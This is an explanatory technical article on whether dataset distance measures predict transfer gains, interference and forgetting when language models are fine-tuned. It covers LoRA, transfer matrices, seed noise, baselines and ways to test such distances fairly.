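# How well dataset distance measures predict transfer and interference in language models

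## What transfer, interference and dataset distance mean

A dataset distance is a number that measures how far apart two datasets are. Researchers usually compute it before training a model on either one. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) lists uses such as federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their data, and checking synthetic data. A more ambitious use is predicting how much training on one dataset will help with another. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, started from the intuition that knowledge should transfer more easily between similar datasets than between distant ones. Someone choosing what to train a model on first would then pick the dataset closest to the task of interest.

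The question is whether the distance between two datasets predicts how training a language model on one affects its performance on the other. Developers train the model on the source dataset and measure the effect on the target task.

Measuring that effect directly takes a lot of compute, because every source needs its own training run and every target its own test. Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, tested more than 3,000 combinations of tasks and data sizes drawn from 33 datasets. Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, used about 1,400 GPU-hours on four benchmarks in eleven languages, with no model larger than 8 billion parameters. A reliable distance would save most of that work, but researchers still dispute whether any distance is reliable enough. A survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Understanding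 Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, found little consensus on which measure to trust, because their ranking changes with the sources, the targets and the way each study scores them.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from the text around them. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. BERT-Base, a 2018 Google model used in many of the older transfer studies, has 110 million of them, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The parameters are arranged in layers, and text passes through the layers in order. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token and outputs a new one, called the token's hidden state. BERT-Base has 12 layers, and each of its hidden states has 768 numbers.

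Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the dataset, so a confident wrong answer raises the loss far more than a less confident one. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, from θ to θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is a small step size.

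Fine-tuning means taking a model pretrained on a large, general body of text and training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer parameters. It freezes the pretrained weights, adds two thin matrices, B and A, alongside a weight matrix W₀, and trains only those, so an input x produces W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. The shared inner dimension of B and A is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million for full fine-tuning. B starts at zero, so the model's outputs are initially the same as the pretrained model's.

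### Transfer gain and the transfer matrix

Transfer gain is the change in target performance that training on the source causes, relative to a model that skipped the source. Vu and colleagues define it as a proportion:

transfer gain = (score with source − score without source) / score without source

A model that scores 66 with the source and 60 without it has a proportional gain of 0.10. Dymkiewicz and colleagues report gains in percentage points, which would be +6 here. For a single target task, both units rank the sources in the same order, because the baseline score is the same for every source. A rise from 30 to 36 on another target is also +6 points, but its proportional gain is 0.20, so a study that pools many targets can get a different correlation from the same runs by changing the unit.

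A transfer matrix collects these results, with one row per source dataset and one column per target task. The small matrix below comes from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, who fine-tuned nine models with LoRA on one benchmark at a time and tested them on the others. ARC-Challenge has science questions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, HellaSwag has everyday situations to continue sensibly, and Global-MMLU has knowledge questions from many subjects. Entries are in percentage points, averaged over models and languages, with source and target in the same language.

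| Source dataset | Global-MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | – | +0.14 | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| HellaSwag | +2.55 | +0.36 | – | −0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | +3.09 | – | +0.24 | −0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.71 | −0.43 | +1.24 | – |

Transfer differs by direction in these results. Training on ARC-Challenge raised Global-MMLU by 3.09 points, while training on Global-MMLU raised ARC-Challenge by 0.14. Gains on Global-MMLU are also high whatever the source. In the same study's breakdown of the variation in these same-language, cross-task results, the choice of target accounted for about 49% and the choice of source for about 2%. The predictable variation in such a matrix therefore comes mostly from which targets improve easily, and a forecaster could learn that without comparing datasets.

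Details of the training set-up also affect the rows. TruthfulQA was the strongest source on average, but the team trained on its full question-and-answer text and on only the answer tokens for the other three benchmarks. They suggest this difference may explain part of its strength.

### Three experiments that go by the name of transfer

Studies of transfer run at least three different experiments, and a distance that forecasts one of them need not forecast the others.

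In source-then-target training, also called intermediate-task training, the developer fine-tunes a model on the source, then on the target, and compares it with a model fine-tuned on the target alone. A positive gain means that the source supplied a better starting point, and the second stage may undo damage from the source. Vu and colleagues used this method throughout their study and found that the gain depended heavily on the amount of target data. When they chose the best source of the same broad type for each target, the average gain was 5.4% with all the target's training data and 47% with only 1,000 examples.

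In a direct test, the developer fine-tunes the model on the source, skips the second stage, and tests on the target. The baseline is the model before fine-tuning. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used this method. This experiment most closely matches the worry that routine fine-tuning will damage some unrelated ability, since nothing afterwards repairs the damage.

Joint training mixes the two datasets and trains a model on both at once. The natural comparison is again a model trained on the target dataset alone.

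Weller, Seppi and Gardner (2022), in *When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate Fine-Tuning*, compared joint training with source-then-target training on the same pairs of datasets. They took the nine datasets of GLUE, a suite of English language-understanding tasks, and trained DistilRoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, on every ordered pair with five random seeds. The two methods differed significantly in 53 pairs. In 49 of those, joint training did better if the target had fewer examples than the source, and source-then-target training did better if it had more. With the large question-pair dataset QQP as target, source-then-target training averaged 88.9 and joint training 85.6. With the much smaller CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, source-then-target training averaged 46.4 and joint training 52.7.

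The team then cut one source, MNLI, to various sizes, from a third of the target's size to three times its size. The better method changed when the source and target were about equal in size. The kind of text and the kind of label stayed the same throughout, so a distance that reflects only content would have given the same forecast at every size.

### Interference and forgetting

Interference occurs when training on one dataset harms performance on another task, whether the training is sequential or joint. It is common. In the source-then-target experiments in *What to Pre-Train on?* (Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2021), 53% of source-target combinations with RoBERTa produced a gain and 44% a loss, and only five of the eleven targets benefited on average. Dymkiewicz and colleagues report a much lower harm rate of 11.4% for cross-task transfer within one language, but they ran a direct test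 and count only drops of at least one percentage point, so the two figures are not comparable.

The training recipe changes the amount of harm too. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues raised the LoRA rank from 8 to 128 on a subset of their grid, the harm rate rose from 3.8% to 18.8%. They also repeated those runs with full fine-tuning. The effects correlated well with LoRA's (0.83), but the two methods agreed on whether an effect was positive or negative in only about 67% of cases. Many of these effects are small, so some of the disagreements are probably noise. Still, a distance computed from the data alone gives the same prediction for both methods.

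Let g_S be the gradient of the source loss and g_T the gradient of the target loss. A small training step on the source changes the target loss by approximately −η(g_S · g_T), where η is the learning rate and the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the products. The target loss therefore falls if the dot product is positive and rises if it is negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) uses this sign to define transfer and interference between two examples, and *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) derives the same condition for whole tasks. The approximation holds for one small step, but a fine-tuning run takes many, and the gradients change along the way.

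In joint training, the conflict arises within each step, when gradients from different tasks push the same parameters in opposite directions. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that giving each task its own parameters would be difficult. Across 15 tasks in a Llama and a Qwen model, most of the neurons and parameters active for one task were also active for others.

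Forgetting is interference in sequential training, where the model loses something it could do before. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced a standard measure of it. They train a model on a series of tasks and test it on all of them after each one. For each earlier task, they subtract the accuracy just after the model learned it from the accuracy at the end of training. The average of these differences is called backward transfer, and a large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. Their results also form a matrix, but unlike in a transfer matrix, each row describes a model that has trained on every task so far, so an entry mixes the effects of several sources.

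Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers out of a hundred and gains ten others has the same accuracy as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare answers to individual questions. They count a question as forgotten if the model got it right before training and wrong after, and as backward transfer if the reverse happened. They then subtract the changes expected from guessing, since a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both before and after training would appear to forget 25% of them on average. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, most forgetting was low to moderate, with spikes in cultural and general knowledge after instruction tuning.

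In some of the forgetting, the model also still had the ability but failed to show it. A model specialised for code might answer a question about a US president and then start writing code, and a few worked examples in the prompt partly restored normal answers. A forecast of forgetting can therefore predict the drop in score correctly even if the model still has the knowledge.

### What makes a number a distance

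Alvarez-Melis and Fusi treat a dataset as a set of input-label pairs and seek a distance that depends only on those pairs. Mathematically, a distance must be zero between identical things and positive otherwise, the same in both directions, and no greater than the total distance through any third point. Many of the measures that the literature calls dataset distances meet only some of these conditions, and many are actually similarities, where a higher number means the datasets are closer.

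The measures fall into three families. Embedding distances compare the hidden states a model produces for the two datasets' texts, often after averaging them into one vector per dataset. Gradient-based measures compare the parameter changes that training on each dataset would produce. One variant, the Fisher embedding, instead compares which parameters each task is sensitive to. Optimal transport measures compute the smallest total distance the examples of one labelled dataset must be moved to match those of the other. The best known is the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD).

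Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proved that OTDD is a metric, and computing it requires no training. They object to many alternatives because their results depend heavily on the model used to probe the data.

A distance in the strict sense is the same in both directions, so it can't capture asymmetric transfer. The measured gains from ARC-Challenge to Global-MMLU and back, for example, were 3.09 and 0.14 respectively. The gradient dot product has the same limitation, since g_S · g_T equals g_T · g_S. To first order, one small step on the source changes the target loss as much as an equal step on the target changes the source loss. The asymmetry in a transfer matrix must come from other factors, such as the number of steps each dataset supplies, the drift of the gradients during training, or how much room a target score has to rise.

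A symmetric distance is less of a problem when ranking candidate sources for a fixed target, because only transfer in one direction matters. But it cannot show which of two datasets should come first. Tang, Yuen and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* when they ordered tasks for sequential fine-tuning. They started with a symmetric distance built from gradients and simple statistics such as answer length, then added separate terms for direction, including a reward for placing complex tasks early and a penalty for ending on a task likely to disturb the earlier ones.

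### A test pair with swapped labels

A small example is useful for checking any of these measures because we know the right answer in advance. Two datasets contain the same inputs, x = −1 and x = +1, but the first labels them 0 and 1 and the second labels them 1 and 0.

Any model that gives one answer per input is right about that input in exactly one of the two datasets, so its accuracies on the two always add up to 100%. Suppose a model starts out answering 1 to everything and so scores 50% on both. In a direct test, training on the first dataset raises its accuracy there to 100% and lowers its accuracy on the second to 0%, a transfer gain of −1, the worst possible. In source-then-target training, enough further steps on the second dataset raise its accuracy there to 100%, the score it would have reached without training on the first, so the gain is 0. Joint training in equal shares pushes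 the model towards a probability of one half for each label. Its answers are then close to random, and it scores about 50% where training on the target alone would have given 100%, a gain of about −0.5.

The conflict arises only when the inputs don't indicate the task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that the same input can need different answers in different tasks, and that a task descriptor removes the ambiguity. In a language model, an instruction in the prompt can serve as the descriptor, so a single model could learn both labellings.

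## How to test whether a distance predicts anything

A distance passes a fair test if it predicts transfer gains that weren't used to build it, and does so better than simple baselines. Researchers first settle on the outcome measure and training protocol, measure how much results vary between repeated runs, and compute the baselines. They then compute the distance and test it on target tasks or models that they set aside at the start. If they compute the distance first, they can adjust the other choices until it looks good, often without noticing.

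### Fixing the outcome and the score

The outcome to predict is the transfer gain under one stated protocol, which covers the kind of experiment (source-then-target, direct or joint), the model, the training recipe and the unit of gain. Researchers also need to decide in advance how they will score the predictions, because different scores can favour different methods. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) built 715,000 experiments with image models by varying the candidate sources, the target and the scoring measure. Even small changes altered which prediction method performed best. Earlier papers had already disagreed about two of these methods, with NCE beating LEEP in one paper and losing to it in two others. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) notes that the target and the scoring measure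 had the most influence.

Six scores cover most of what researchers want to know.

| Score | What it measures | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely gain follows a straight line as distance grows, from −1 to 1 | Does each extra unit of distance cost about the same gain? |
| Spearman correlation | The Pearson correlation of the ranks | Do larger distances go with smaller gains, whatever the shape of the curve? |
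| NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) | The quality of a whole ranking, with extra weight on the top places | Do the good sources sit near the top of the list? |
| Regret@k | The performance lost by taking the best of the top k picks in place of the best source overall | What does a developer lose by following the ranking? |
| AUC (area under the curve) | The chance that a random harmful pair has a larger distance than a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing | Does the distance separate harm from no harm? |
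| RMSE (root mean squared error) | The typical size of the forecast error, in points | How far off is the predicted gain? |

For distances d and gains g, with averages d̄ and ḡ, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(d − d̄)(g − ḡ) / √[Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²]

A good distance is large where the gain is small, so the correlation between distance and gain should be negative. Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ widely on the same data. In *Where to start?*, Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022) checked whether a low-compute test of 22 fine-tuned models predicted their average gains as starting points for further training. The Pearson correlation was 0.78 and the Spearman correlation was 0.46, most likely because a few extreme models accounted for much of the linear fit.

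Both correlations treat all sources as equally important, while a developer cares mainly about the best few. Regret@k addresses this:

regret@k = (best score from any source − best score among the top k picks) / best score from any source

If the best source gives 80 and the best of three picks gives 78, regret@3 is 2.5%. But if the target scores 76 without any source, the best pick achieves only half of the available gain. Regret@3 also assumes that the developer will do three training runs, one with each pick, and keep the best.

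NDCG needs more care, because a score of 0.8 means little without the score of a random ranking. NDCG adds up (2^rel − 1) / log₂(i + 1) over the ranking, where i is a source's place in the list and rel is its value to the target, and then divides by the total for the ideal order. *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the target score in points as rel, so each extra point doubles a source's weight. If three sources give scores of 62, 61 and 60, even the worst possible order has an NDCG of 0.74. Random rankings averaged 77.9 out of 100 in that study, compared with 0.47 out of 1 for RoBERTa in *What to Pre-Train on?*.

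AUC requires a cut-off for harm, which researchers should set in advance. RMSE requires converting distance into points of gain, so the researcher fits a line from distance to gain on some pairs and measures the error on others.

### Seed noise and the ceiling it sets

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that changing a single weight early in training could lead two otherwise identical runs to different end points. Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialised ones, but their stability varied greatly between tasks.

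The effect on scores also varies between training runs. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters three times each, and its baseline method's scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points on tests of knowledge, maths and coding. Some gains in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' matrix are smaller, such as the 0.14 points that ARC-Challenge gained from Global-MMLU, although those entries are averaged over models and languages and so vary less than a single run.

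Safety scores can vary much more. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, with five seeds and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, the share was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Testing also added some variation. One model's score changed when they ran the benchmark on it five times with some randomness in its answers.

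Fine-tuning on the source dataset can add noise to transfer results even when scores on that dataset barely vary. Choshen and colleagues fine-tuned 20 models on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. All 20 scored between 86.5 and 87.5 on MNLI, but their average scores when used as starting points for other tasks ranged from 74.5 to 79.

Relative gain depends on the baseline run, which uses no source dataset, as well as on the transfer run. Lin and colleagues found that the best relative gain on COPA, a small question-answering target, was 7.69% with one seed, 16.94% with another and 26.78% with a third. These percentages fit baseline scores of 65, 59 and 56, and best scores after transfer of 70, 69 and 71. If those were the scores, the sources did about equally well each time and most of the variation in gain came from the baseline. A baseline that is low by chance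 raises the gain from every source on that target, so the ranking of sources stays the same, but any correlation that pools several targets will change.

Seed noise limits how well any distance can correlate with measured gains, because a distance between datasets can't predict the effect of a random seed. On average, even a perfect predictor's correlation is at most the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences between dataset pairs. If real gains and seed noise both have a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the ceiling is about 0.71. Averaging three seeds cuts the noise variance to a third and raises the ceiling to 0.87, and averaging ten raises it to 0.95. In this example, a distance that correlates at 0.65 with single-seed results is nearly as good as a perfect predictor, so comparing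 it with 1.0 would understate how well it predicts.

Averaging over training seeds helps in practice. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models trained with three seeds. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero while another gave a much higher one, but scores averaged over the seeds correlated strongly with those of the original fine-tuned model.

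### The baselines and how each can imitate a distance

Some cheap facts about a source or target can produce the same pattern as a distance, so the test has to include them.

Source size is the easiest predictor to obtain. Choshen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between a source's training size and its average gain. When they varied the size of individual sources, more data increased the gains from good sources such as MNLI and the losses from bad ones such as QQP. A distance can also reflect source size, because a large sample covers more kinds of text and so tends to contain something close to any target.

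Task type means the form of the task, such as multiple choice or sequence tagging. Multiple-choice questions look alike whatever their subject, so an embedding distance may group datasets by format rather than subject. Evidence on whether task type alone predicts transfer is mixed. In *What to Pre-Train on?*, placing sources of the same type as the target first improved the rankings in 77 of 99 cases. Lin and colleagues found that the best sources for COPA changed with the seed and included a paraphrase dataset and a semantic-similarity dataset.

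Some targets have room to improve and others don't. When a study pools them, a distance that happens to be small for the first group will correlate with gain even if it can't rank sources for any single target. A developer can estimate this room. Choshen and colleagues used one strong source, MNLI, to forecast the largest gain that each of 14 targets would get from 66 published models, with a correlation of 0.94.

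Output length affects how a model answers as well as how much it trains. A model trained on one-word answers may start giving one-word answers to maths problems that need working. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, found that training on FLAN, a collection of classic language tasks, lowered scores on most benchmarks, and short answers may be one reason. But across all their datasets, average text length correlated only modestly with gains. Long and short texts also tend to have different embeddings, so a distance may partly measure length.

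Label balance is the share of each answer in a dataset. A source in which 80% of the answers are "yes" pushes the model towards "yes", which helps on a target with mostly "yes" answers and hurts on one with mostly "no". If both datasets have mostly "yes" answers, their gradients will point in similar directions even if their subjects have nothing in common. Balance can also distort the measured transfer. In *What to Pre-Train on?*, RoBERTa scored exactly 62.17 on BoolQ, a yes-or-no task, both without a source and after training on each of 15 of the 42 sources. Each figure is an average of five runs, so the model was almost certainly giving the more common answer every time. Because those 15 sources have identical gains, no distance can rank them.

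Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Harada and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and found that sources with lower perplexity for the base model tended to give larger gains, and that perplexity predicted gains better than embedding similarity did. A source's perplexity doesn't depend on the target, but it can correlate with distance to the target, because ordinary text that a model predicts easily may also be close to most targets.

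The hardest baseline to beat is the source's average effect, meaning its mean gain across other targets. Choshen and colleagues fitted the gains for 22 sources and 22 targets using one number per source and two per target, with no term for specific pairs. The mean squared error was 4.2, compared with 9.6 when they shuffled the gains at random. The typical remaining error was therefore about two points, and a pairwise distance can reduce only this error, some of which is noise. They also ranked 66 models once for all targets and tried the top three on each of 14 targets. The largest loss on any target, relative to the best of the 66, was 1.62 points.

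Probe runs, such as those that informed the design of *TuneAhead* (2026), are also an alternative to any distance, but they take more compute because they involve some training.

### Incremental predictive value

Incremental predictive value is the accuracy a distance adds once the simple baselines are already in the prediction. To measure it, a researcher forecasts held-out gains from the baselines alone, forecasts them again from the baselines and the distance together, and subtracts:

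incremental predictive value = RMSE(baselines) − RMSE(baselines + distance)

The same comparison works with regret or AUC. A distance with a strong correlation can still have an incremental value of zero, as the invented matrix below shows. Each cell gives the gain in points, followed by the distance in brackets.

| Source | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 (5) | 7 (8) | 6 (8) | 8 (7) |
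| B | 6 (7) | 5 (10) | 4 (13) | 5 (10) |
| C | 4 (12) | 3 (12) | −1 (15) | 2 (13) |
| Average | 7 (8) | 5 (10) | 3 (12) | 5 (10) |

Across the nine pairs, the correlation between distance and gain is −78/84, or −0.93. Two other scores look perfect. Regret@1 is zero because A is both the closest and the best source for every target, and the AUC is 1 because the only harmful pair, C with target 3, has the largest distance.

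Some of this could reflect target difficulty, since target 1 has the largest gains and the smallest distances. Subtracting each target's average from its column removes that effect and leaves a correlation of −54/60, or −0.90.

Subtracting each source's average from its row as well leaves gains of +1, −1, 0 for A; −1, 0, +1 for B; and 0, +1, −1 for C. The remaining distances are 0, +1, −1 for A; −1, 0, +1 for B; and +1, −1, 0 for C. Multiplying them pair by pair gives two products of +1, two of −1 and five of 0, so the correlation is 0. After target difficulty is removed, the distance therefore predicts only which source is good on average, not which source suits which target. A developer who always trained on A would also have zero regret.

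The distance could still help a developer who has no transfer matrix and so doesn't know that A is the best source on average. A distance that takes little compute and identifies A could save many runs. The fair comparison is then with other facts that are easy to compute, such as size and perplexity. If the developer already has the matrix, the distance adds nothing. The differences that remain after both subtractions are only one point, so with a point of seed noise they might not be real.

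Target averages made little difference here, but they can matter a lot. In *What to Pre-Train on?*, the results for BERT and RoBERTa correlated at 0.94 across all settings and at 0.68 on average within a single target. More generally, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) explains that two groups that show no correlation separately can show a strong one together if the groups differ on both variables.

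An imperfect baseline can make a distance look predictive when it adds nothing. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Controlling for recorded temperature left almost no correlation between sales and deaths (−0.02). Controlling instead for people's rough ratings of the heat left a correlation of 0.33, and a false link like this appeared in 92% of 10,000 repeats. More data makes the error more likely, because the leftover correlation is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample.

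A source's average effect, estimated from a few targets with one seed each, is a rough measure of the source's quality. A distance that merely tracks source quality will then seem to improve the forecast. The improvement may be real, and a developer can use it, but it is not evidence that the distance measures a relation between source and target. More seeds and targets reduce the problem.

### Choosing the layer before seeing the gains

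Most distances require a researcher to choose settings, such as which layer's hidden states to compare, how many examples to sample, whether to take the logarithm of the distance, and how heavily to weight labels against text. Trying many settings and reporting the best one inflates the result, because some settings will fit the noise.

When a distance is unrelated to the outcome, its correlation with the outcome across 13 sources still falls beyond ±0.55 about 5% of the time. If a researcher tried 32 layers and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would exceed that threshold would be about 81%. Neighbouring layers give similar distances, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. False positives also have larger correlations in small samples. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated unrelated variables and found that the correlations that passed the significance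 test by chance were around 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations, and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

A correlation is biased upwards if it is measured at a layer chosen using the same outcomes. In a mild example of this, Harada and colleagues correlated weight change at each layer with the gain in accuracy, found that the correlation peaked about 60% of the way through the network, and then examined the relation at that depth model by model. They had some separate support for choosing that depth, because the geometry of the embeddings also began to change at about that point. They measured weight change rather than a distance between datasets, but the same bias would affect a distance.

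Brain imaging researchers argued publicly over this problem. *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion* summarises the case made by Vul and colleagues, who found reported correlations between behaviour and brain activity "puzzlingly high" given the reliability of the measurements. They attributed this to researchers choosing brain regions that showed an effect and then measuring the effect in those same regions. For dataset distances too, a correlation well above the noise ceiling probably comes from selection.

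Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend choosing settings on one part of the data and testing them on another. For a distance, that means picking the layer and scale on some targets, keeping them fixed, and reporting results only for the other targets.

### Testing on held-out targets and models

Pairs that share a dataset are not independent. The worked matrix has nine pairs but only three sources, and if the run on A goes unusually well, all three of its gains rise. When researchers use the same 22 datasets as sources and targets, replacing one changes the distances to the other 21.

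Treating such pairs as separate observations makes weak evidence look strong. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a study in which researchers measure ten people twice. With ten independent values, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to be significant, but if the researchers wrongly count 20 values, the threshold falls to 0.44.

A permutation test is more reliable. The researcher keeps the gains fixed, shuffles which source each row of distances belongs to, recomputes the correlation, and counts how often it is at least as strong as the real one. The three sources in the worked example have only six possible orders, so the p-value can't be below 1/6, or about 0.17. Treating the nine pairs as independent would give a p-value below 0.001.

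The split between training and test pairs needs the same care. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* describes Park and Marcotte's scheme for biological pairs, which sorts test pairs by what they share with the training pairs. For transfer, the training pairs can include both the source and the target of a test pair, only the source, only the target, or neither. A forecaster can use row and column averages to predict transfer when both appear in training, but when neither does, it can rely only on properties of the datasets.

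Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, show how much a careless split can inflate scores. In predicting which drugs act on which proteins, a baseline that ignored the drug and used only each protein's share of positive pairs had an AUC comparable to that of advanced models. They then built test sets in which every drug and every protein had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative pairs. The baselines fell close to chance, and a leading model dropped sharply towards their level. Other metrics on the original test sets had not exposed the problem.

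The relevant test for a developer with a new task leaves out one target's entire column. The researcher uses the remaining columns to estimate each source's average effect, choose the layer, and fit the line from distance to gain, then forecasts the missing column and repeats this for every target. Cutting a small target from a large dataset adds sampling noise, and *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* warns that many studies draw such a subset with only one seed.

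Testing a distance on held-out models shows whether it still works when the developer changes the model. Harada and colleagues compared ten base models and found that benchmarks improving together in one model usually did so in the others. Relations between training datasets were much less stable. Two sources could have similar effects in one model and conflicting effects in another. A distance tuned on one model therefore needs to be tested on another before anyone relies on it there.

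## Distances computed from embeddings

The simplest embedding distances compare only the average hidden states of two datasets, while others also account for how the hidden states spread around those averages.

### From texts to one vector per dataset

The researcher first chooses a model, a layer and the tokens to include from the inputs, the answers or both. Pooling then turns a text's token vectors into one vector, usually by averaging them or keeping only the last. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text.

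Vu and colleagues proposed a simple version called TextEmb. They run each input x through pretrained BERT, average the final layer's hidden states over the input's n tokens, and then average over the dataset D:

h(x) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ(x), summed over the tokens i

μ_D = (1/|D|) Σ h(x), summed over the inputs x in D

They compare the source S with the target T by the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

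cos(μ_S, μ_T) = (μ_S · μ_T) / (‖μ_S‖ × ‖μ_T‖)

The distance is 1 minus this cosine. Every text counts equally in μ_D, whatever its length, and μ_D has 768 numbers however large the dataset is. If a prompt template supplies 80 of the 100 tokens in each text, it makes up 80% of the average, so two datasets that share a template can look alike even if their subjects are unrelated.

Sentence-embedding distance uses the same formula with a different model. Sentence-BERT and similar encoders are versions of BERT trained further so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. *What to Pre-Train on?* used encoders trained on entailment and sentence-similarity data. Some of that data also served as candidate sources and targets in the study, so sentence-embedding distance is hard to compare directly with TextEmb on the classification tasks.

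Both methods need little compute. For 42 sources and a target with 1,000 examples of 128 tokens each, *What to Pre-Train on?* estimated 1.1 × 10¹³ multiply-accumulate operations (each a multiplication followed by an addition), assuming the source vectors already exist. Fine-tuning all 42 source models on the target for one pass through its data would take 1.38 × 10¹⁵, about 125 times as many.

### Why raw cosines cluster near 1

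In many language models, the hidden states of all texts share a large component, which makes the cosines between them high whatever the texts are about. Suppose three datasets have the average hidden states A = (20, 1), B = (20, 2) and C = (20, −3). The cosine is 0.999 between A and B and 0.980 between A and C, although A and C have opposite signs on the only coordinate that varies. Centring subtracts the average of all three, (20, 0), from each, which changes the cosine to 1 between A and B and to −1 between A and C.

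Averaging over a dataset makes the clustering worse. Differences between individual texts partly cancel out, while the common component stays the same size.

The pooling method also affects embedding distances. *Lost in State Space* (2026) ran ten unrelated sentences through Mamba, a language model that updates a running state as it processes each token. The average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.9999 using the final states and 0.453 using the average of each sentence's token outputs.

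*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes work which found that a model's embeddings for the tokens in its vocabulary spread almost evenly around a centre that lies away from the origin. Researchers had earlier thought that these embeddings occupied a narrow cone. One study attributed the centre's shift away from the origin to Adam, a common training algorithm. Centring the embeddings removes a shift of this kind.

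Centring subtracts the mean of a pool of reference datasets, so the resulting cosines depend on the pool. With only two datasets in the pool, their cosine is −1 however similar they are. Adding a dataset to a larger pool changes every cosine in it. The straight-line distance between two dataset averages does not depend on the pool, because subtracting the same vector from both leaves their difference unchanged.

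Cosines can also mislead because, in some models, a few dimensions vary far more than the rest and dominate the comparison. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 similarity measures on scoring how similar pairs of sentences were, using 19 encoders, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in Spearman correlation on the ten encoders with well-spread embeddings, but by 0.055 on the nine whose variance was concentrated in a few directions. The best alternatives on those nine compared the rank order of the coordinates or added up absolute differences, which limits the influence of any one dimension.

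When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine recovered most of its lost performance, but this also discards any useful information in those directions. The share of variance in the most variable dimension is a quick check for the problem, and it predicted the gain from switching measures with a rank correlation of 0.86. Most plain language models in the study had concentrated variance, while most purpose-built sentence encoders did not. TextEmb uses a plain language model, so it is more prone to this problem than sentence-embedding distance. These tests compared sentences, so they don't show how much the correction helps in predicting transfer.

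Researchers now routinely centre hidden states. For example, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, centre the vectors before computing every measure they report, because a few dimensions can dominate similarity while contributing little to what the model does.

### Comparing the spread as well as the average

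Two datasets can have the same average embedding but contain very different texts. If one dataset is half legal documents and half recipes, its average lies between the two subjects and may be close to the average of a dataset that contains neither. Such mixtures are common. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika et al., 2020) measured whether texts were closer to others from their own dataset than to texts from a neighbouring one. Most scores were slightly negative, meaning that the datasets overlapped.

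The Fréchet distance keeps the average and the covariance, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. It treats each set of vectors as a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, with mean m and covariance matrix C:

d² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

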